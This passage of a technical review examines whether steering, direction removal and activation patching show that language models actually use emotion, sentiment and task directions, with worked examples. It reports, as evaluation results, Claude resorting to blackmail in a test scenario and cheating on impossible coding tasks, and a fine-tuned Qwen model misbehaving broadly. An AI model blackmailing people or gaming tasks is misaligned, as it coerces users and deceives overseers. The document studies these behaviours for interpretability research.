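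This limits what we can conclude from the blackmail result, which comes from one scenario. More runs of that scenario would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how often the "desperate" vector has the opposite effect in other scenarios. The coding evaluation gives somewhat better evidence that the effect generalizes, because the pattern was fairly consistent across its seven tasks.

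### What predicts reliability

Braun and colleagues found two features of the training examples that predict whether a steering vector will work. The first is whether the differences within individual pairs of examples point the same way. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.24, so the average describes neither pair well. The second is how cleanly the two groups of examples separate along the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

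Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (spread of the positive examples + spread of the negative examples)

Here μ is the difference in means, and the spread is the variance summed over all the numbers in the activation. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly each vector steered the model. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, and also after controlling for the layer.

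To understand why well-separated examples produce better vectors, the researchers built artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. This suggests that well-separated examples work better because their difference in means is closer to the model's direction, although the results from real models are only correlational.

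However, the artificial data contained no confounds, because only the true feature differed systematically between the two groups. In the two-dimensional example of desperate and other texts, μ is (3, 4) and each group has a total variance of 2, so the ratio is 25 / (2 + 2) = 6.25. The groups are clearly separated, but the vector gives more weight to sentence length than to desperation. A high ratio indicates that the vector captures some consistent difference between the groups, which may not be the labeled one.

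Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, appear to contradict these findings. Across 50 behaviours, they found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the steered text expressed the trait. The conflict may come from how they measured these two quantities. They didn't divide the size of the difference by the spread, and a difference of 10 separates two groups poorly if each has a spread of 20. They also scored how strongly the text expressed the trait, not how much steering changed it, so a trait the model already shows would score highly even with a useless vector.

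Another explanation for unreliable steering is that the geometry differs between inputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, start from the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so a vector for one concept also moves others, and its effect depends on which concepts are already present in the input.

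For each test input, Gao and colleagues defined an axis by comparing the activation on the original prompt with the activation after adding an instruction to express the concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. When they shrank the perpendicular part in Gemma 2B, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They conclude that the perpendicular part both helps to activate the concept and makes the output less stable. But shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, and shortening any steering vector might have both effects. Replacing the perpendicular part with a random perpendicular vector of the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

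They also asked whether inputs with similar axes respond similarly to steering. The correlation between the similarity of two inputs' axes and the difference in the steering strength at which the concept first appeared was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that this geometry does not reliably predict how an individual input responds. An axis taken from one layer and one token could also be a poor measure of how similar two inputs are. Either way, the result is compatible with the findings on signal-to-noise, because signal-to-noise predicts how well a vector works on average over a dataset, not what it will do to a particular prompt.

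## Removal experiments: does behaviour depend on the direction?

Steering can show that extra desperation makes Claude blackmail more often, but not that desperation contributed to the blackmail it committed unsteered. To test this, researchers remove the direction from an otherwise untouched model and see whether the behaviour still occurs. Removal tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour, while adding it tests only whether it is sufficient, so removal comes closer to testing the fourth of the five claims, ordinary use.

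A direction can pass the addition test and still fail the removal test. Adding it can be enough to produce a behaviour, but if the model can also produce that behaviour without it, removing the direction won't stop the behaviour.

### Removing a direction and subtracting a vector

To remove a direction, researchers measure how far each activation lies along it and take away exactly that much. For an activation x and a vector u of length 1, the new activation is

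x′ = x − (x · u)u.

In the earlier toy model, u was (0.6, 0.8) and the average desperate text had the activation (5, 2). Its readout is 4.6, so the part to remove is 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), which leaves (2.24, −1.68). The new readout is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. The activation's component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 2.8 both before and after the removal.

Negative steering differs because it subtracts the same vector from every activation. Subtracting (2.76, 3.68) also brings the average desperate text's readout to 0. But the text with activation (3, −1) has a readout of only 1.0, and the same subtraction lowers it to −3.6, well below the −0.4 of the average text without desperation. In that case the subtraction does more than remove desperation, so the 0% rates of blackmail and cheating with "desperate" subtracted don't count as removal results.

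The overshoot is easy to produce. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found a direction for good news in three small models and subtracted it while the models processed 50 emotionally neutral prompts. Between 70% and 84% of the prompts shifted towards negative valence. The prompts contained hardly any good news to remove, so the subtraction must have added something like bad news.

Even exact removal can overshoot, because a readout of zero isn't always neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every intervention on a single scale, where +1 is the intact value, −1 is the value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose the readout is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4 and each unit is worth 2, so setting the readout to zero puts it at −2 on this scale. A researcher who meant to delete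 the information about truth has instead given the model a signal twice as strong as that of a false statement. One remedy is to set the readout to its average value m, by adding m × u back after the removal.

### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a direction for positive and negative sentiment from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They gave the model one-sentence film reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:" and checked whether it rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

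They found the direction with distributed alignment search. This method looks for the direction along which swapping values between positive and negative texts most changes the model's prediction. The results were:

| Intervention | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in the score gap between right and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Remove random directions at every token | over 99% | under 1% |
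| Remove sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's whole activation with the average comma's | 81% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the first intervention eliminated 38 of the 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas eliminated 18 of those points, or 36%.

The comma results are the most informative. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model apparently stores the sentiment of the preceding words there and uses it later. Removing one direction from the commas did as much damage as replacing everything the model had stored on them, so nearly all of what the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random directions, which most meaningful directions would pass.

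The same result shows that it matters where researchers remove a direction. Removing it only from words like "terrible" would have missed the copies on the punctuation. In a separate task about two people's moods, Tigges and colleagues found that the full stops had 0.29 times as much influence as the phrases before them when the question followed closely, and 1.15 times as much when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between.

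The study has two limitations. The search picked the direction for its effect on the answer, so the direction may include other things that push the model towards "positive". Accuracy also stayed 12 points above chance, so the model has some other way to reach the answer.

### Emotion directions in newer models

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports even larger effects. Radwan built a valence axis from about 450 short texts on nine emotions and removed it at every layer and token. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3 1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3 8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

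However, Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on the unaltered model's activations and then applied to the activations after removal. A classifier that relies on the axis will fail once the axis is gone, whether or not the model ever used that axis. In the toy model, the readout would be 0 for every text, so a probe with its threshold at 2.1 would classify none of them as desperate. If half the texts were desperate, the probe's accuracy would drop to 50%, close to the 50.5% reported for Qwen3 8B, even if nothing later in the model had changed.

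Radwan's steering results give another reason to doubt the removal results. Adding the axis shifted the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen models, where removing it appeared to do the most harm. A broken classifier is the simpler explanation for this pattern, although a model could depend on a direction and still not respond when more of it is added.

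Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their two Qwen models' own probabilities for "positive" and "negative". When they removed the space spanned by their eight emotion directions, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

That comparison is still unfair, because the emotion space holds more of a typical activation than a random space does. Removing the emotion space changed 4.7% of the activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for random spaces. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced the emotion removal until it changed activations by the same amount as random removal. On tweets, the loss from emotion removal was then only 2.4 and 1.1 points greater than the loss from random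 removal. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither figure was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

The smaller numbers do not measure the full effect of removing the emotion component, because the matched version removed only part of it. The change in squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so that fraction was only about √(0.77/4.66) = 41% in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) = 21% in the larger. Since most of the component remains, the matched version tests whether the effect is specific to that component, but hardly tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A better control would be to remove in full another set of directions that is unrelated to emotion and holds just as much of the activation.

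The "emotion" label is also uncertain. Khan and colleagues computed a direction from tweets labelled positive or negative, and 57–59% of that direction's squared length lay in the emotion space. The models may therefore depend on general sentiment and not on anything specific to joy or fear.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured the effect of removal on freely written text, using a version of Qwen2.5 32B that misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning. Removing the model's "persona" direction cut the rate of misbehaviour from about 21% to about 10%. Removing random directions, a control matched for how coherent the text remained, left the rate near 22%, which rules out incoherent writing as the explanation for the drop. About half of the misbehaviour remained after the persona direction was removed, so "necessary" here means that the behaviour partly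 depends on the direction.

### When removal changes nothing

A removal experiment can only detect the loss of a behaviour that the model already showed. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, edited the weights of 25 open models so that no layer could write along a direction for pain. They ran 100 conversations in which the user insults the model, rejects its work or denies that it has feelings. In 24 of the models, the replies were essentially unchanged. But most of the original replies had agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no feelings, so, as Tagliabue and colleagues point out, there was no distress to remove. Only the small Gemma 2 2B changed, and it began to treat the hostility as a joke in 17 of 100 replies. It never did so when a fear, negative-emotion or random direction was removed instead.

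They also checked whether each removal had worked. Editing the weights reduced the readout to zero at every layer, but a method that removed a different direction at each layer lowered it by only about 40%. If behaviour doesn't change under the second method, that may be because much of the direction is still present.

The blackmail scenario would suit a removal test better, because the unsteered model already resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Researchers would need about 175 runs with the direction intact and 175 with it removed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22% to 11%.

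Even a well-powered test can miss a direction that the model uses, because other parts of the model may compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and found that the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

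Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is not a response to damage at all. They studied four open models judging whether statements are true. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of its preference for the right answer. Many later components pushed against those neurons even in the intact model. With λ as the position on the scale described earlier, a later component's contribution was roughly

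contribution = b + γλ,

where b and γ are fixed numbers and γ is negative for a component that pushes back. Suppose b is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model (λ = 1) the component contributes −2. When researchers remove the main signal (λ = 0), it contributes +1, and it looks as though a backup has switched on. If the main neuron had been contributing 10, the total falls from 8 to 1. That is a loss of 7, so removal understates what the neuron contributed but correctly measures how much the answer depended on it.

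Partial removals can distinguish this from a real backup, which a single deletion can't do. A backup should stay inactive until the signal drops far enough, whereas the formula predicts that the response changes in a straight line as the signal drops. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines using three settings and predicted two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 fitted the formula's account, and 52 of those counteracted the removal.

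These experiments removed components, but a similar problem can arise with directions. If a model represented desperation along two directions and either was enough to make it cheat, removing one at a time would suggest that it used neither. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding such backups among components by removing the main circuit and then looking for parts that have become important without it. A model can also rebuild what researchers remove. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour, which the paper calls derailing, fell from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. When a random direction was removed instead, 19 and 23 replies derailed.

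### When removal changes too much

Removing a direction thoroughly can also damage the model's general abilities. In the misalignment study, the researchers removed a second, independently built direction at every layer, and the model stopped writing coherent text. Its rate of almost any complex behaviour would have fallen, so an experimenter who measured only one such behaviour could have mistakenly concluded that the direction was necessary for it.

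Milder side effects are harder to notice. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers removed directions linked to empathy from three models and compared the results with five random removals. Most removals had no large effect. Where a judge model did give lower empathy scores, changes in reply length explained most of the drop. A separate classifier still found less empathy after the researchers adjusted for length.

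Removing a direction can also disturb a second property. In the toy model, the second number tracked short sentences, and removing (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 2) lowered it by 3.68 while lowering the desperation number by only 2.76. If the model writes worse code afterwards, the cause may be the loss of information about sentence length. Removing a direction that the model never ordinarily uses can even affect behaviour, by shifting parts of the activation that would otherwise have stayed constant.

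As in steering experiments, useful controls include removing directions for related concepts, such as fear or urgency, and checking that the model can still solve ordinary coding problems.

### What neurons and attention heads add

A direction says nothing about which parts of the model write it or which parts read it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the writers of six emotion directions in Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the model 480 short everyday situations and told it to reply to each in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They ranked neurons by

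contribution = activation × (w · v),

where w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream and v is the emotion direction. They ranked attention heads by setting each one's output to zero and measuring how far the emotion readout fell.

On 480 new situations, the researchers set the highest-ranked neurons to zero at the last token of the prompt. The readout fell steeply with the first two to four neurons per layer, then levelled off. Attention heads gave a similar curve, while ten random selections of neurons or heads had almost no effect. Next, the researchers dropped the instruction to be emotional and strengthened the same components by adding the average change an emotion produced in them. The readout rose, again mostly because of a few components.

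Wang and colleagues' removal results don't establish that the components are necessary for emotional expression, although the researchers conclude that they are both necessary and sufficient. They scored removal by the readout, not by what the model wrote, so the model might still have written angry replies without those neurons. Setting a neuron to zero directly removes its contribution to the readout, which is 1.5 for a neuron with an activation of 3 and a w · v of 0.5. Removing a random neuron usually changes the readout very little, because it writes almost nothing along the direction.

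The evidence for sufficiency is much better because it comes from generated text. When Wang and colleagues strengthened a set of neurons and attention heads across all the layers, GPT-4o-mini rated 99.65% of replies as showing the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering vectors. They also checked its ratings by hand.

The results held up less well in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing neurons followed the same pattern, but removing random attention heads was no longer harmless. Removing one per layer lowered the readout by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. The ranking of heads in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of which heads matter specifically for emotion. Amplifying the components at double strength produced the right emotion in only 66% of replies, and in 18% for anger.

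To show that a model uses a direction, researchers also need to find the components that read it. Tigges and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for film reviews written from a template. They identified nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the word "movie", and others carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers replaced everything these heads took from the adjective and verb with the equivalent from a review of the opposite sentiment, 97% of predictions flipped. When they replaced only the part along the sentiment direction, 58% flipped. The direction alone was therefore enough to flip more than half of the predictions, but the heads also use information outside it.

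Knowing which components read a direction would also let researchers remove it more selectively. If they found the attention heads that read the "desperate" direction when Claude faces an impossible coding task, they could remove it from the input to those heads only. If Claude then cheated less, general damage to the model would be a much less plausible explanation.

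## Comparisons with natural activations: does steering reproduce what the model does by itself?

When researchers add or remove a direction, they put the model into a state that it may never enter by itself. To check whether it does, they compare the edited activations with natural ones, which the model produces on ordinary inputs with no intervention. This comparison is another way to test the fourth claim, ordinary use. It is needed because a direction can track a concept and change the output both when researchers add it and when they remove it, even if the model never uses it.

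### How an unused direction can pass the earlier tests

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a toy model's activation has two numbers. The first is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second sets the output but is 0 on every input, so the output is always 0 and the model makes no use of the concept. They call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

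Now take the direction halfway between them, u = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Its readout is 0.71 with the concept and −0.71 without it, so it tracks the concept perfectly. Activation patching along this direction gives one run of the model the readout from another:

new activation = old activation + (readout in other run − readout in this run) × u

Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, as though the model had been using the concept. But the output rises because the patch changes the second number, even though the difference in readout came from the first.

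Steering gives the same misleading result. Adding 1.41 × u to (−1, 0) also produces (0, 1), and subtracting it instead lowers the output to −1, so the effect is graded and reversible. Removing the direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the output depend on the concept when it didn't before.

Removing a direction can make it look necessary even when the network doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues built a small network that takes in a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always 0, so the output is always x and comes entirely from the third. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which changes the output to −x + x = 0 for every input. An experimenter would conclude that the network depends entirely on this direction.

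Replacing the whole activation is a simple way to detect the problem in the two-number model. Changing (−1, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the output at 0, because the second number stays the same. If patching one direction changes the output much more than patching the whole activation, the one-direction patch has probably created a combination of values that the model doesn't produce by itself.

How researchers compute the direction also matters. In this model, difference in means gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), and adding that has no effect. Researchers find the misleading direction only when they search for one that changes the output, as distributed alignment search does. Emotion vectors computed from stories are therefore less exposed to this problem than the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found by such a search.

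### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small. The prompt introduces Mary and John, then says that John gave milk to someone, but stops before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

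The team used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much of the score gap between the right and wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the team patched | Score gap removed | Predictions flipped |
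|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, patching one direction removed nearly half of the gap, while patching everything slightly widened it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as we would expect if the model uses the direction there.

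The team also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so this is good evidence that such directions can arise from linear algebra alone.

### What remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation can have a large part that lies along these disconnected directions. On this view, a representation could still be faithful even if removing that part eliminated most of the effect.

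They illustrate this with the three-number network, where everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along this part from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output rises to only 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the full effect, so the right answer appears to fail the test.

However, this result depends on patching along a vector shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues first rescale the vector to length 1. With rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' point, although they expected it to strengthen it. In a network with a single output, activations affect the output only through their component along one direction,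 and both vectors reduce to that direction once researchers remove their other components.

The toy network therefore can't settle the argument. Makelov and colleagues concede that its labels are artificial, because rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components. They think that would give a worse explanation, since attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

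Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a score gap can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components with effects of this size would be enough to change it.

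In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model give one answer. That seems right, and it makes this experiment weaker evidence than the one about names.

Both sides accept that patching can produce an effect through a route the model was not using. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this as an interesting discovery about the network's latent structure. They could well be right, but a route that works only during an intervention doesn't show how the model ordinarily produces the behavior.

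Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers compute at a token has to pass through it. They checked GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 and found no direction that all the later components ignore. Sofroniew and colleagues also worked in the residual stream, so their emotion vectors are unlikely to have a fully disconnected part, though they could still contain dormant parts.

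### Edits that switch on hidden pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a mean-difference vector can change a model's decision through a unit that is never active on natural inputs.

In their example, an activation has four numbers. Inputs of class A give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read these numbers, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative:

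- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network outputs "A" if any unit is above zero. One kind of A input activates unit 1, the other activates unit 2, and B inputs activate none. Unit 3 is inactive on all four inputs.

The average of A minus the average of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 rises to 0.5, and the network answers "A". The steering therefore worked through a unit that the network does not use to recognise A. With the second B input, the same vector activates unit 1, which the network does use to recognise some A inputs.

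The vector is exactly as long as the average natural difference between the classes, so keeping the steering strength within the natural range does not prevent the problem. The edited activation is unnatural because of its combination of values. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Similarly, a "desperate" readout that is ordinary in a plea for help might be very unusual in a routine spreadsheet summary.

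A hidden pathway can also have effects that don't show up in an experiment. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. After the same edit to the first B input, the network outputs "A" when this signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the edit, a signal between 0.75 and 1 would not produce "C". An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

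These examples are constructed, but Grant and colleagues measured real departures from natural activations for mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search. In each case, edited activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. The departures may be harmless if they do not affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues do not claim that the original findings were wrong.

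As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the search to keep edited activations close to the average of natural ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this training reduced departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. The training makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out, and the researchers have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

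### How far steering leaves the natural range

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a random vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt would produce. The theorem concerns exact equality, so even a tiny random change to an activation would almost surely fail to match any natural one, just as a random point on a line is almost surely not a whole number. It doesn't establish whether steered activations are far from natural ones, or whether the difference affects the model.

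The size of steering vectors is more informative. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that they often need to be about as long as the activation, or longer. It proposes using a diffusion model trained on natural activations to move steered activations back towards the natural range while keeping their meaning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of ability under strong steering to distance from the natural range, but its model assumes this link.

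*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests why large vectors might be necessary. It proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back into its basin. Steering would then work by pushing the activation into a different basin. On this account, small pushes should do little and somewhat larger ones should have abrupt effects. The curves for blackmail and cheating in Claude are smooth instead, although averaging over many tokens and runs could hide abrupt changes.

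### Editing a state that the model computes from

In one case that Shih and colleagues tested, an edit did change something the model later used. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The team used two sets of rules, the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, which update the hidden bit differently.

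The researchers edited the layer 12 activation at the token for the current hidden bit and left the written text unchanged. The edit was the mean activation for the opposite hidden bit minus the mean for the current one, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace. If the model computes from the edited value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to that value, which the researchers can work out exactly because the rules are known.

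The model's next hidden bit matched this prediction 80% of the time for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. When the same kind of edit was made in a random space, or in the space perpendicular to the chosen one, the bit matched about 2% of the time. A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 93% and 94% after the same training.

Two further tests check that the edit supplies a state and not an answer:

- Move swap: as in the earlier example of the running total, the researchers keep the edited state and change the next move. The model's answer matched the move it received more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.
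- Conflicting continuation: they insert an activation from another run that was in the desired state but went on to a different next state. The model applied its own next move 80% of the time for Q₈ and copied the other run's continuation 20% of the time. For D₈ the figures were 90% and 10%.

The experiment also distinguishes unusually clearly between information a probe can read and information the model uses. The team trained another copy of the model on the same moves and final answers, but without the intermediate states. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token in both copies, since the token explicitly encodes it. But the same edit left the second copy at chance, so the model had to learn to use the bit even though it was already readable.

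The edit still had an effect when the model wrote its own sequence of states. The next state followed the edit 90% of the time for D₈ and 66% for Q₈, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The final answer followed it 85% of the time for D₈ and 72% for Q₈.

Shih and colleagues also traced how the value reaches the next step. For Q₈, cutting one attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. For D₈, cutting any single link removed at most 24%, but cutting four together removed 69%. The stored value needed only one or two dimensions, so a compact state can still be read by several components.

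This setting is favourable because the researchers trained the model to write states down and knew the update rule. The result shows that a natural-sized difference in means can change a state the model uses in its computation. So when a steering vector fails to change such a state, the difference-in-means method alone can't explain the failure.

### Task vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues also examined function vectors, a common kind of steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. In the Q₈ model, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the two edits changed the activation in mostly different ways. The function vector was 2.2 times as large as the direct edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the space that held the state.

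The main comparison used ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to convert present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. The examples were right in "correct" prompts, but the researchers mixed up their answers to make "shuffled" prompts. Steering was supposed to make the model answer correctly despite the shuffled examples.

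This design provides a natural activation to aim for, namely the one from the matching correct prompt. As a reference, the researchers copied the final token's activation from the correct prompt at the steering layer and at every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They expressed every other effect as a percentage of the reference effect on the log-probability gap between the right answer and an alternative:

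| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at all later layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Task vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Task vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change, enlarged to steering size | 61% | −10% |
| Another task's vector, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same size | 18% | −32% |

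The task vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost none either. So the vectors did not work by recreating what the model does at that layer when it performs the task.

The last three rows give the figures for the difference in specificity mentioned earlier. Llama's response is specific to the direction but fails the natural-size test, so there is no evidence here that the model ordinarily uses the vector.

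The two failures at natural size are related, because if replacing the whole activation at one layer does nothing, a vector of the same size is unlikely to do better there. The choice of layer may explain both. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. Those heads come after the steering layer, so the natural activation at that layer may hold little information about the task at the final token. The natural change could be much larger, and more effective, a few layers after the heads. Repeating the test there would show how much of the 77-fold gap comes from steering early.

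Another experiment tested whether the model quickly turns an added vector into a task state of its own. The researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already converted the vector, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The effect evidently depended on the added vector itself through most of the model's layers.

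The second experiment reassigned the answers to arbitrary labels. In one prompt the first label meant the right answer, and in another the second label did. Let g₀ and g₁ be the change that steering makes, under each assignment, to the first label's score minus the second's. The part that follows the meaning is

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2,

and the part that stays with the same printed label is

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2.

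If a vector raised the first label's score by 1 when that label was right and lowered it by 1 when it was wrong, S would be 1 and T would be 0. The measured S was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so steering pushed slightly towards the wrong answer. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meanings 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The vectors therefore don't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

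Shih and colleagues caution that they tested only one task, one layer and one strength per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They add that the difference between Qwen and Llama could come from the tasks. Replacing only the final token's activation also leaves the shuffled examples in place at earlier tokens, where later layers can still use them. The task state might be spread across several tokens or form later in the network. The paper uses "unnatural" to mean only that the added vector is much larger than the matching natural change.

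Their criterion doesn't depend on those particular numbers. An edit that changes the model's answer shows control, and if the edit is at an early layer, it also shows that later computation responds to it. To show that the edit changed a state, researchers have to vary what happens next and check that the model uses the edited value each time the way it would use the proposed state.

### Steering along curved paths

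Steering may also push activations outside their natural range because it moves them in a straight line, while the model's own activations follow a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop.

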